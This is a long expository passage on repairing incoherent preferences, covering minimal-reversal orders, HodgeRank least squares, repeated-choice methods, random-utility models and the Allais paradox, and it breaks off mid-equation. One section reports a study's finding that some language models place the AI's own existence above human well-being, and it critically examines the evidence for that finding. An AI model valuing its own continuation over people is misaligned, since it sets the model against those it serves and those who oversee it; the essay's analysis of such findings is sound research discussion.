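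The number of pairwise preferences in a set of rules is a poor predictor of repair time. Among the richer sets over seven features, one with 1,368 preferences took 448 seconds to repair, while another with 1,709 took 10 seconds. These merged, random sets were also severe tests, because even the smallest repairs in the nine-feature cases discarded more than a third of the rules. One person's rules would presumably conflict less, but no experiment on real people's rules supports this.

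### How much the hardness matters

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of options grows. An agent can still reach coherence, since any linear order is coherent, and small cases remain easy. For a person choosing among a dozen flats, a phone can find a nearest order in an instant, using about 600,000 elementary steps. The problem becomes hard for an agent with hundreds of options, many cycles and no obvious structure in its preferences, or for one whose options are combinations of many features.

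Even then, simple methods often come close to the best answer. In the introduction to the 2010 reprint, Karp writes that the success of many such methods "remains a mystery". In the 1970s he tried to explain it by analysing how they perform on random problems, but there was no way to show that random problems resemble the ones people face. Similarly, nobody has measured how much larger quick repairs of real people's preferences are than the smallest possible ones.

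An agent can also get some of the advantages of a nearest order without finding one. It can start with any linear order and swap two neighbours whenever it strictly prefers the lower one. Each swap restores one preference and affects no other pair, so with 20 options the process stops after at most 190 swaps. If the agent's preferences already formed a linear order, the method recovers it and so satisfies Identity. It also keeps the shopper's Christmas ornaments above the candles, for the same reason that a nearest order does.

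Swapping neighbours can still produce an order that reverses more preferences than necessary. Suppose an agent ranks 20 options consistently from 1 to 20, except that it prefers option 20 to option 1. In the order 20, 1, 2, …, 19, every neighbouring pair already matches the agent's preferences, yet the order reverses 18 others. Moving option 20 to the bottom, as Slater and Alway's method would, leaves only one reversed. Such moves take little computation, so an agent should try them before stopping.

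Whether the agent should keep looking for the exact minimum depends on how much finding it would help. Because the count treats firm and casual preferences alike, an order that reverses 13 casual ones may suit the agent better than one that reverses 12 firm ones. Weighting the preferences by firmness would correct for this, but the problem would be no easier, because equal weights are a special case. An agent with only rough weights has little reason to spend years of computing time to find an order that reverses 12 preferences instead of 13.

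## Repair that uses the strength of preferences

Repair is much easier when an agent can put a number on how strongly it prefers one option to another. The agent can then adjust the strength of each preference slightly instead of only keeping or reversing it, and a standard calculation finds the best adjustments quickly. But preferences with strengths have to meet a stricter standard of coherence, and the result of the repair depends heavily on how one measures the strengths.

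### Strengths that add up

Suppose a woman would pay up to $3 to swap b for a, up to $2 to swap c for b, and up to $1 to swap a for c. Let Y(a,b) be the strength of her preference for a over b, so that Y(a,b) = 3 and Y(b,a) = −3. If each strength is the difference between two options' scores, the strengths around any loop must sum to zero, because every score is added once and subtracted once:

(s(a) − s(b)) + (s(b) − s(c)) + (s(c) − s(a)) = 0.

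Her strengths sum to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and a trader could take at most $6 from her on each round of a money pump.

The condition rules out more than cycles. Suppose she prefers a to b by 1, b to c by 5, and a to c by 1. These preferences give a consistent ranking of a, b, c, but the strengths around the loop sum to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5. If b is better than c by 5 and a is better than b, a cannot be better than c by only 1.

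As with cycles, checking loops of three options is enough if the agent has compared every pair. If it hasn't, this check can miss an inconsistency. For example, if an agent compares four options only in a ring, there are no loops of three to check, but the strengths may still not sum to zero around the ring.

### The least-squares repair

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, look for the scores whose differences best match the stated strengths. They call the method HodgeRank, after the branch of geometry it comes from, and designed it for ranking things like films from many people's ratings. It minimises the sum, over all the pairs that someone has compared, of

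w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j))²,

where w(i,j) is the weight of the comparison, such as the number of people who made it. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives one equation for each option i:

the sum over j of w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j)) = 0.

The equation means that the part of the preferences the scores don't explain counts, in total, as much for each option as against it. This part therefore consists entirely of loops, and Jiang and colleagues call it cyclic.

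Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so one can choose scores that sum to zero. If the agent has compared every pair and all comparisons have equal weight, the equations then reduce to

s(i) = (1/n) × the sum over j of Y(i,j).

For the woman with the loop of 3, 2 and 1, this gives:

- s(a) = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
- s(b) = (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3
- s(c) = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

The repair subtracts 2, a third of the loop's total of 6, from each strength. She now prefers a to b by 1, is indifferent between b and c, and prefers a to c by 1, which reverses her earlier preference for c over a.

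If some comparisons are missing or have unequal weights, repairing preferences over n options requires solving n equations in n unknowns, which takes about n³ steps. For 1,000 options that is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. By contrast, finding the smallest change that turns the preferences into a ranking is NP-hard.

The method also fills in missing comparisons. If an agent prefers a to b by 3 and b to c by 2, but has not compared a with c, the scores put a above c by 5. This works only when a chain of comparisons connects the options. If someone has compared fruits with one another and cars with one another, but never a fruit with a car, the standard solution gives each group an average score of zero. It then ranks a good apple above a mediocre car without any evidence.

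### Repair without reported strengths

One can also use HodgeRank when the strengths are unknown by giving every strict preference a strength of 1, as niplav does. In niplav's example with seven options and 49 nearest orders, least squares subtracts 1 from the strength of each preference in the cycle. This leaves b, c, e, f and g tied, with a above them and d below, which is the sensible answer if the agent can accept ties.

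If the agent has compared every pair, this version ranks the options by how many others they beat minus how many beat them. It therefore leaves any linear order unchanged. It also keeps a group on top when the agent prefers all its members to everything else. Suppose there are k options in the group and m outside it. Each member beats all m outsiders and loses to at most k − 1 options, while each outsider loses to all k members and beats at most m − 1 options. So wins minus losses is at least m − k + 1 for a member and at most m − k − 1 for an outsider. niplav conjectures that the same holds when some pairs haven't been compared, and found no exception in any graph with up to five options or in random samples of graphs with up to 13.

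In niplav's computations, HodgeRank preserved fewer of the already consistent parts of the agent's preferences, on average, than edit distance did.

### Why dropping the weakest preference gives a different answer

The woman could also repair her loop, whose preferences have strengths 3, 2 and 1, by dropping the weakest one, her preference for c over a. She would then rank a above b and b above c, whereas least squares makes b and c tie.

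Dropping a preference only has to break the cycle, so it can leave the strengths 3 and 2 as they are. Least squares also requires the strengths to add up. Keeping both 3 and 2 would put a above c by 5, which changes the third strength by 6. That single change has a square of 36, while three changes of 2 have squares that sum to 3 × 4 = 12, so least squares spreads the change evenly.

In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues (2008) show the difference geometrically. With three options, the three strengths are the coordinates of a point in space. The strengths that add up form a plane through the origin, and least squares moves the point to the nearest place on that plane, here from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 0, −1). The strengths that merely avoid a cycle fill six of the eight regions around the origin, one for each ranking. Dropping the weakest preference moves the point to the edge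 of the nearest region, at (3, 2, 0). With n options there are n! such regions but still only one flat surface, which is why least squares is much faster.

The 2008 version also considers minimising the absolute errors instead of their squares, which reduces the influence of a few wildly wrong strengths. This does not settle the woman's case, because every way of dividing the 6 among her three preferences has the same total error. She could take all 6 from her preference for c over a and get the ranking a, b, c, or take 2 from each preference and get the tie.

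Least squares can also reverse a preference that is not part of any cycle. In the earlier example, the woman prefers a to b by 1, b to c by 5, and a to c by 1. Her scores are 2/3 for a, 4/3 for b and −2 for c, so b moves above a, even though she prefers a to both other options. Her direct comparison puts a ahead of b by 1, but this is outweighed by her comparisons with c, which together put b ahead by 4. If she is sure of her ranking and less sure of the numbers, this is a bad repair. She could instead use the best-fitting scores that do not reverse her ranking, which here would make a and b tie.

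### Reading the cyclic part

Since the differences between the scores are at right angles to the cyclic part, their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original strengths. The woman's strengths of 3, 2 and 1 have squares that sum to 14. The cyclic part accounts for 12 and the differences between the scores for only 2. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Here it is so large that the ranking deserves little trust.

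They stress that the cyclic part need not be error. A person who judges options by several criteria can have preferences that really are cyclic, and when the cyclic part is large, there is no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycles.

Where the loops occur also matters. Gourmets' combined preferences might form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all of them prefer the second set of foods to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the sets but not within them. Inconsistency confined to loops of three is often of this kind, while loops that run through many options without any inconsistent loop of three cast doubt on the ranking as a whole. Separating the two kinds of inconsistency takes much more computation than finding the scores, up to about n⁹ steps when there are no gaps.

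### Preferences over continuous options

Many options differ by degree, such as in how much wealth or security a person has. In 2020, Michael Aird, working with Justin Shovelain, represented preferences over such options as a field of arrows, each showing which change the person would like from that point. As niplav summarises the proposal, a utility function fits the arrows only if they have no curl, where curl is the continuous counterpart of a loop that doesn't sum to zero.

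For example, let x be how much more security a woman has than today and y how much more wealth, and suppose her arrow at (x, y) is (1 − y, 1 + x). Today she wants more of both, but the richer she gets, the less she cares about security, and the safer she gets, the more she cares about wealth. No utility function can produce both effects, because an extra unit of wealth would have to change her interest in security by exactly as much as an extra unit of security changes her interest in wealth. Here the first change is −1 and the second is +1.

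A trader can exploit the mismatch with four exchanges:

1. She gains a unit of security while poor, which is worth 1 to her.
2. She gains a unit of wealth while safe, which is worth 2.
3. She gives up the security while rich, which costs her nothing.
4. She gives up the wealth while unsafe, which costs her 1.

She is back where she started, but by her own reckoning she has gained 2, so she would have paid for the tour.

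The repair splits the arrows into a part that follows a utility function and a part that goes round in circles. Within a circle centred on her present position, the best-fitting utility function is x + y, and the remaining arrows, (−y, x), go round the centre. Aird considered the core idea solid but its practical use more speculative. One obstacle is that nobody can report an arrow for every point, so an adviser would have to ask about a limited number of points, and a graph might then work just as well.

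### Where the strengths come from

The strengths need a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the ranking. In the loop of 3, 2 and 1, b and c tie. If the woman instead reported the squares of these numbers (9, 4 and 1), b would score −5/3 and c would score −1, so c would rank above b. If she reported the square roots, b would rank above c. All three sets of numbers put her preferences in the same order of strength, so anyone who knows only that order cannot tell which ranking is right.

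Jiang and colleagues encountered this problem when they ranked six films that Netflix customers had rated. They measured the strength of preference between two films in three ways: the average difference between their ratings, the average ratio, and how many more customers preferred one film than preferred the other. Each measure put the same three films on top, but in a different order. *Shakespeare in Love* came first by two of the measures, and *Witness* by the third.

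The cyclic share of the squared strengths also depended on the measure. It was 0.77 for differences and 0.30 for the count of customers. For ratios, Jiang and colleagues report 1.15, which must be a slip or the result of mismatched weights, because the cyclic part cannot exceed the whole. They also found that in two loops through *Witness* and *October Sky*, the average cyclic part was about four times the gap between the two films' scores, so they advise against trusting the order of those two.

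If several people supply the numbers, they can gain by exaggerating. In niplav's example, one voter gives a 4 points and b 3, a second gives b 4 and c 3, and a third gives c 4 and a 3. These preferences form a loop in which each has strength 1, so all three options score 0. If the first voter reports 5 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, the scores become 1, 0 and −1, and a, the voter's favourite, wins. A person who repairs her own preferences in private has no reason to exaggerate, but an agent made up of competing parts might, and so might a customer who knows how a recommendation system will use her ratings.

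### Repeated choices as a measure of strength

One can offer the same choice several times and see how consistent the answers are, instead of asking for numbers. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed such a method for patients with cancer of the larynx who had to choose between radiotherapy and surgery. The patients compared possible outcomes that traded life expectancy against quality of speech.

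Each patient makes every choice an odd number of times, usually three or five. The method assumes that the more often she gives the same answer, the more likely it is to reflect her true preference. It builds up a ranking as follows:

1. Accept every preference that was the same each time, along with everything these stable preferences imply by transitivity. If they form a cycle, stop.
2. Among the most consistent of the remaining preferences, accept one that concerns a pair not yet ranked, along with everything that now follows.
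3. Repeat the second step until every pair is ranked.

The method reverses a preference only when preferences it has already accepted imply the opposite, so it never reverses a stable preference. It takes about n⁴ steps.

If the stable preferences form a cycle, Maas and colleagues recommend reconsidering the data, because the cycle may be genuine. For example, someone might choose the job with the higher salary unless the salaries are close, in which case they choose the one with the shorter commute. This rule can produce the same cycle every time, so repeating the comparisons won't remove it.

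One of their examples has four options and three repetitions. The subject always chose x over y, x over z, y over z, and z over w. She also chose w over x and w over y, but only two times out of three. The methods disagree about how to repair this:

| Method | Ranking | Preferences overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | w, x, y, z | z over w (3 out of 3) |
| Maas and colleagues | x, y, z, w | w over x and w over y (2 out of 3 each) |
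| Least squares on the margins | x, then w and y tied, then z | z over w, w over x, and w over y (now a tie) |

The margin is the number of times she chose one option minus the number of times she chose the other. Least squares ranks w above z, even though she chose z over w every time, because w's two narrow wins and z's two heavy losses together outweigh that choice. If she is sure she prefers z to w, the method of Maas and colleagues is better here.

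Maas and colleagues' rule of putting the most consistent preferences first can go badly wrong, however, as a referee pointed out to them. Suppose someone makes each choice 11 times and always ranks 100 options in the same order, x₁ to x₁₀₀. She chooses another option, w, over x₁ seven times out of 11, but chooses each of the other 99 over w six times out of 11. Because her preference for w over x₁ is more consistent than those 99 preferences, the method accepts it before them. By transitivity, w then ranks above all 100 options, and the method reverses 99 narrow majorities. Maas and colleagues agree this result is questionable and think w should come last. Least squares on the margins would put w between x₅₄ and x₅₅, which is reasonable for an option that wins about half the time against each of the others.

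Such cases are probably rare. Of the eight patients who completed the repetitions, five had no cycles. Maas and colleagues judged one of the other three too inconsistent, and for the remaining two their method found a ranking with the fewest reversals. They also simulated people who have a true ranking but make random errors. The method found a ranking with the fewest reversals 97% of the time with five options, and about half the time with 15. With 15 options and three repetitions, the stable preferences formed a cycle in 10% of cases even though every simulated person had a true ranking. Five repetitions reduced this to 1%, so a stable cycle after only three repetitions is weak evidence that a person's true preferences are cyclic.

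A deeper problem is that people can choose consistently even when their preference is weak. Someone offered $11 or $10 will take the $11 every time, but she doesn't care much about the extra dollar. Repeated choices show how easily a person can tell which option she prefers, which is a good reason to trust her answer, but they don't show how much she would lose if a repair reversed it.

### Contradictions as noise

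Random-utility models go further and treat every contradiction as noise around a single utility scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person chooses x over y depend only on the difference between their utilities:

log(P(x over y) / P(y over x)) = u(x) − u(y).

If her choices follow the model exactly, the log odds sum to zero around every loop, so one can use them as strengths in HodgeRank. The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) points out that HodgeRank also measures how inconsistent the data are.

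Thurstone's model instead draws each option's utility afresh from a bell curve whenever a choice comes up. If option x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The person chooses x more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean. The model can produce an occasional cycle by chance, but it has no room for a person who tends to choose in a cycle.

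Suppose someone chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 80% of the time, and c over a 60% of the time, with equally many trials for each pair. The Bradley-Terry utilities with the highest likelihood rank a first, b second and c third. They predict that she chooses a over b 63% of the time, b over c 53% of the time, and a over c 67% of the time, but she chose a over c only 40% of the time. Chance could explain the mismatch if there were two or three trials per pair, but not if there were a hundred, in which case the Bradley-Terry noise model would be wrong about her. The fitted utilities are the same in both cases, so one has to check how well they fit her choices before using them to repair her preferences.

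### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the preferences of large language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about. The researchers presented each chosen pair several times in both orders, and used the share of answers in favour of an outcome as the probability of preferring it.

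Larger models gave more decisive answers and were more consistent when the wording or order changed. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often preferences among three sampled outcomes formed a cycle. The rate fell sharply with model size, to below 1% for the largest. They conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow, including some that place the AI's own existence above human well-being.

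The fitted utilities alone could not support that conclusion, because the procedure would assign utilities to any set of answers, even random ones. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also test how well the utilities predict the models' preferences. The cycle rate is better evidence because it does not depend on the fit. Two of the eight possible sets of strict preferences among three outcomes are cycles, so random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models' rate is below 1%, so their answers follow something close to a single order.

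The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B", like the woman who must choose between her egg and her album, cannot report that it has no preference. Also, if a model always answered "A", averaging over both orders would make it appear to prefer each outcome exactly half the time. The fit would record this as indifference, although the model had not compared the outcomes.

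A low cycle rate also doesn't show what the order is based on, since a model that always chose the longer description would have no cycles either. Calling the order a value system requires evidence that it also guides what the model does when it isn't asked to compare two sentences.

Some incoherence remains in any case. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so if 1% of these were cyclic, there would be about 200,000 cycles. If these cycles are noise, they should mostly involve outcomes with nearly equal utilities, like the gourmets' disagreements about hamburgers and hot dogs. Cycles among outcomes with very different utilities would suggest that the fit had imposed an order that the model's preferences do not have.

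### When the list of options changes

Preferences can also become incoherent because the agent learns that its options were not what it thought. Someone may value the continuation of her life, then read thought experiments about teleportation and divided persons and come to doubt that continuation is a single thing. She will probably try to carry the value over to her new understanding of the world rather than give it up. niplav proposes using HodgeRank for this.

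The agent first states what share of each old option falls under each new one. In niplav's example, the agent used to rank land animals above air animals and air animals above water animals, but now wants preferences about mammals, birds, fish and insects. Land animals turn out to be half mammals and half insects. Air animals are 45% birds, 45% insects and 10% mammals, and water animals are 90% fish and 10% mammals. Each old preference then adds to the new ones its strength multiplied by the two relevant shares. Since land animals are half mammals and air animals are 45% birds, a preference of 1 for land over air animals adds 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 to the preference for mammals over birds.

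Suppose the agent also preferred air to water animals by 1 and land to water animals by 2. The old strengths would then add up, but the new ones do not. After opposing contributions cancel, the agent prefers mammals to insects by 0.03, but it prefers insects to birds and fish by more than it prefers mammals to them. Least squares gives insects a score of 0.375, mammals 0.3, birds 0 and fish −0.675. Insects score higher than mammals because some mammals belong to the air and water groups, which the agent likes less.

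This way of carrying preferences over can create inconsistency even when the agent has learned almost nothing. Suppose it prefers a to b by 1, b to c by 1, and a to c by 2, then discovers that a comes in two equally common kinds. Each kind gets only half the strength of a's preferences, so the agent now prefers it to b by 0.5 and to c by 1, while still preferring b to c by 1. These strengths are inconsistent, because the preferences for each kind over b and for b over c add up to 1.5, but the agent prefers each kind to c by only 1. After the repair, both kinds of a score 0.375, b scores 0 and c scores −0.75. If the scores serve as utilities, the agent now prefers b to a coin toss between a and c, though it was indifferent between them before.

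It also matters when the agent makes the repair. niplav gives an example with two changes in a row, which starts with a preference for a over b by 1:

- In the first change, a becomes d with a share of 0.28, and b becomes c with a share of 0.57 and e with a share of 0.43. The agent now prefers d to c by about 0.16 and d to e by about 0.12, and has not compared c with e.
- In the second change, d turns out not to exist. A share of 0.014 of c becomes f, while e becomes f with a share of 0.34 and g with a share of 0.66.

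If the agent waits until the end to repair its preferences, it has none left, because all of them involved d. It is then indifferent between f and g. If it also repairs them after the first change, the scores give it a preference for e over c of about 0.04, because e lost to d by less than c did. This preference remains after d disappears and leaves the agent with a very slight preference for g over f.

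So two agents with the same original preferences and the same discoveries can end up with different preferences because one of them repaired its preferences along the way. niplav conjectures that some other rule avoids this. As stated, the conjecture is trivially true, because a rule that always returns total indifference gives the same result no matter when the agent applies it. It remains open whether a rule that leaves coherent preferences unchanged can do the same.

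## The Allais paradox as a test of repair

Repairing cycles and gaps in an agent's ranking of its options does not resolve the Allais paradox. In the paradox, people make two choices that cannot both maximize expected utility, whatever utilities they assign to the outcomes, although they rank the outcomes sensibly and their choices contain no cycle. Even someone who sees the conflict may not know which choice to change, and some economists and philosophers think that neither is a mistake.

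### The two choices

A person chooses between A1 and B1, and then between A2 and B2:

- A1: $1 million for certain.
- B1: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- A2: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- B2: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A1 and B2. They don't want to risk a certain fortune, even slightly. But when they will probably win nothing, a 10% chance seems about as good as an 11% chance, so they choose the bigger prize. In the early experiments that Mongin (2018) surveys in *The Allais Paradox*, between 27% and 61% of people violated expected utility, mostly in this way.

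Let nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1 and $1 million utility v. Choosing A1 requires

v > 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × v + 0.01 × 0,

which simplifies to 0.11v > 0.10, so v must be above 10/11, or about 0.909. Choosing B2 requires 0.10 > 0.11v, so v must be below 10/11. No value of v fits both choices. A utility function can fit A1 with A2, or B1 with B2, or indifference in both choices if v is exactly 10/11.

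Savage made the conflict easier to see by imagining a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With prizes in millions of dollars, it looks like this:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, it makes no difference whether she chose A1 or B1, or whether she chose A2 or B2. On tickets 1 to 11, A1 pays the same as A2, and B1 the same as B2. So if she ignores the tickets on which her choice makes no difference, she faces the same decision twice and should make it the same way.

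Savage based this reasoning on what he called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republican would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) explain in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used the principle only informally, to motivate some of his axioms. One of these, P2, requires that if two acts have the same result outside some event, replacing that shared result with another does not change which act the agent prefers. Someone who chooses A1 over A2 and B2 over B1 violates P2, because the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay.

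Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom leads to the same conclusion without any tickets. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A1 and B1 each give an 89% chance of $1 million. The remaining 11% chance gives $1 million in A1 and L in B1. A2 and B2 are the same except that the 89% chance pays nothing. Independence requires both choices to follow the person's preference between $1 million and L.

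### Why a preference graph misses the conflict

Suppose we represent the person's preferences among the three outcomes as a graph. She prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing, so the graph is a linear order. A repair that leaves coherent preferences alone would not change it.

Using the four gambles as the options doesn't help. The graph has an arrow from A1 to B1 and another from B2 to A2. The arrows have no option in common, so they cannot form a cycle. Six linear orders of the four gambles agree with both arrows, and repair by edit distance returns all six. One of them is A1, B1, B2, A2, which seems sensible. B1 belongs above B2, for example, because it replaces an 89% chance of nothing with an 89% chance of $1 million. This ranking is complete and transitive over the four gambles, but no expected utility function fits it.

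Graph repair misses the conflict because it checks for chains of preferences that return to their start, whereas independence requires one preference to match another. The conflict appears only if we first use independence to translate both choices into a comparison of $1 million with L. Choosing A1 then becomes a preference for $1 million over L, and choosing B2 becomes the reverse. Even then, we have to remember that both preferences are strict, because arrows in both directions would normally represent indifference.

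niplav tried to represent preferences over lotteries by giving each arrow between outcomes a weight for the strength of the preference. This turned out to be too limited. Suppose an agent prefers a 75% chance of α, with β otherwise, to a 25% chance of α, but prefers a 30% chance of α to a 70% chance. To fit the first preference, the weight must favour α, and to fit the second it must favour β. Drawing an arrow each way would record that there is a conflict, but nobody could work out from the two weights which lotteries the agent prefers.

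The same limit applies to the Allais choices. Moving from A1 to B1 shifts 10 percentage points of probability from $1 million to $5 million, and one point from $1 million to nothing. Moving from A2 to B2 makes the same shifts. If the weights determine how good a shift is, the two moves must be both good or both bad, so no weights can represent her rejecting one and accepting the other.

niplav also considered allowing any preferences whatever between lotteries. This can represent the Allais choices, but it also allows preferences too complicated to write down, such as those of an agent who ranks gambles by whether a computer program could calculate their probabilities. niplav found no method for repairing preferences of this general kind. A reader suggested restricting these preferences until they are just barely well behaved, for example by requiring continuity. This seems more promising,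 since most people who choose A1 and B2 are nothing like the agent who cares about computability.

### Which choice to change

A person with the Allais preferences can become coherent by switching either from B2 to A2 or from A1 to B1. Each repair reverses one preference, so counting changes cannot determine which to choose.

The strengths of the two preferences could break the tie. As an illustration, suppose she prefers A1 to B1 with strength m1 and B2 to A2 with strength m2, both measured on the utility scale from 0 to 1. For a coherent person, the advantage of A1 over B1 is 0.11v − 0.10, and the advantage of B2 over A2 is the same number with the opposite sign. Least squares picks the v that minimises

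(0.11v − 0.10 − m1)² + (0.10 − 0.11v − m2)²,

which gives

0.11v − 0.10 = (m1 − m2)/2.

If m1 is larger than m2, the right-hand side is positive and she should choose A1 and A2; if m2 is larger, she should choose B1 and B2. For example, if m1 = 0.006 and m2 = 0.002, v is about 0.927 and she keeps A1.

The strengths in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. If she likes $5 million at least as much as $1 million, v cannot exceed 1. A coherent person's preference for A1 can then have a strength of at most 0.01, whereas a preference for B2 can have a strength of up to 0.10. If she reported m1 = 0.05 and m2 = 0.01, the formula would give v ≈ 1.09. Unless we added a rule capping v at 1, the repair would reconcile her choices between gambles by making her prefer $1 million to $5 million.

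Asking what she would pay is not a much better way to measure how strongly she prefers one gamble to another. She can promise a large fee for A1 instead of B1 because she is almost certain to become a millionaire, but in the second choice she will probably win nothing, so she can't afford to offer as much for B2 even if her preference is just as strong.

### Savage's revision

Savage himself fell for the paradox. Allais showed him the choices over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage chose the equivalents of A1 and B2, violating his own theory. He later published a version with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000, and described how he had changed his mind:

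1. He laid out the prizes on the 100 tickets and set aside tickets 12 to 100, since on those his choice made no difference.
2. Both choices then came down to whether he would exchange an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000.
3. He consulted his own taste and found that he preferred the gift.
4. He therefore kept his preference for A1 and switched from B2 to A2.

Savage said he still felt drawn to his original choices, but he believed he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small next to the price of the car. But the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio, and concludes that the temptation was a mistake.

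The ticket table shows that the two choices should match, but not which one to change. Savage gave up B2 because he preferred the gift to the gamble. If he had preferred the gamble, the same reasoning would have led him to keep B2 and give up A1.

Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage never explains why his original preference for B2 was the error. They reconstruct his reasoning as a rule by which he forms an overall preference from the one he has assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn. The rule gives him a new preference for A2, but reasoning of this kind cannot remove the old preference for B2. They suggest that the old preference faded once he noticed that it contradicted the new one.

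Savage reasoned his way to A2, but his reasoning started from his taste for the gift, which was an immediate reaction, like his choice of B2. Dietrich and colleagues argue that a conclusion is no more secure than its premises, so the reasoning alone does not make his choice of A2 more secure than his choice of B2.

They also offer a psychological explanation for why he saw the gambles differently. When the gambles come as lists of probabilities, we compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, and the difference seems small. The ticket table instead leads us to compare a 1% chance of nothing with no chance at all, which seems a much larger difference. Similarly, the radio's price seems small as part of the price of a car but not on its own.

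This makes Savage's choice of repair look weaker. By setting aside tickets 12 to 100, he turned A2's 11% chance of a prize into a certain one. If people give too much weight to certainty, presenting the decision this way repeats that mistake. Someone who distrusts her attraction to certainty could reasonably start from her preference for B2, where neither gamble is certain, and change her preference for A1 instead. The car buyer has better grounds for his correction, because the radio costs him $93.85 whether or not he buys a car on the same day.

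Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues more generally that Savage's case for his axioms relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that may or may not be convincing in a given case. The comparison with an outright gift seems to be such an analogy. It persuaded Savage, but someone who thinks a gift is importantly different from an 11% chance of one has no reason to follow him.

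### Other ways to run the lottery

Savage's argument also depends on how he assigned prizes to tickets. As Mongin explains, the economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other assignments give the same probabilities. Suppose a gamble C2 pays $5 million on tickets 91 to 100 and nothing on the others, which is the same 10% chance that B2 offers. A2 pays on tickets 1 to 11, so once we set aside the tickets on which A2 and C2 pay the same, the remaining choice is no longer between a gift and L.

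Someone could therefore accept Savage's reasoning about the table, choose A2 over B2, and still choose C2 over A2 because C2 offers a bigger prize at almost the same odds. If she regards B2 and C2 as equally good, her preferences form a cycle, with C2 better than A2, A2 better than B2, and B2 as good as C2. To avoid the cycle and keep both choices, she would have to prefer C2 to B2, although they differ only in which tickets win.

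*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage can be recast as one about transitivity and the reduction principle, which requires preferences between gambles to depend only on the probabilities of their outcomes. Mongin thinks Savage chose a table that conveniently favoured his case. That is a fair criticism of the table as a complete argument, but it does little to defend the Allais choices. Most people would find it odd to prefer one set of ticket numbers to another, and anyone who agrees that the numbers don't matter still has to answer Savage's argument about A2 and B2.

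### Allais's case for both choices

Allais did not think that anyone needed to change either choice. According to Mongin, later economists misread the paradox as evidence about how people actually behave. Almost everyone at the Paris conference already agreed that real people violate expected utility. Allais was arguing about how a rational person should choose. Mongin reconstructs his argument as follows:

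1. Expected utility does not describe real people, so the question is whether it describes rational ones.
2. Deriving it from axioms does not settle this, because one can ask whether a rational person has to obey the axioms.
3. Rationality in the abstract requires only that people have a consistent ordering of their options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never choose a gamble that is worse by the standard of dominance. These conditions do not imply expected utility.
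4. One can also find out what rationality requires by observing people whom everyone considers rational, and some of them choose A1 and B2.

Allais gave two reasons why a prudent person might choose this way: certainty has a value of its own, and chances can complement each other, so we should not evaluate them separately. For example, an 11% chance of $1 million is worth something different when the other 89% also pays $1 million, because together they guarantee the prize. Independence rules out this kind of interaction.

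The third step is logically correct. A person who ranks gambles in the order A1, B1, B2, A2 has a consistent ordering and respects dominance, yet violates expected utility. But defenders of expected utility can reply that Allais's definition of rationality doesn't imply independence because he left it out. The fourth step is meant to answer this reply, but it is hard to carry out without assuming the conclusion. Allais mostly consulted decision theorists and his own students, and their qualifications do not show that all their choices were rational.

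Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais might have wanted to draw. The weaker is that a rational person may depart from expected utility, and the stronger is that in some circumstances she has to. Mongin thinks the reasons about certainty and complementary chances support only the weaker one. The weaker conclusion would still make repair optional, since a person does not need to correct choices that are already permissible.

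Savage wrote that anyone who still holds preferences in conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. He and Allais therefore agreed that reflection should decide, but it led them to different verdicts.

### Describing the outcomes differently

A person could also keep both of her choices and still follow expected utility theory by denying that "nothing" is the same outcome in each. If she chooses B1 and draws ticket 1, she gets nothing after refusing a certain million. That might well feel worse than losing a gamble she expected to lose.

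Suppose this outcome has utility −d, while ordinary nothing still has utility 0. She now chooses A1 if

v > 0.10 + 0.89v − 0.01d,

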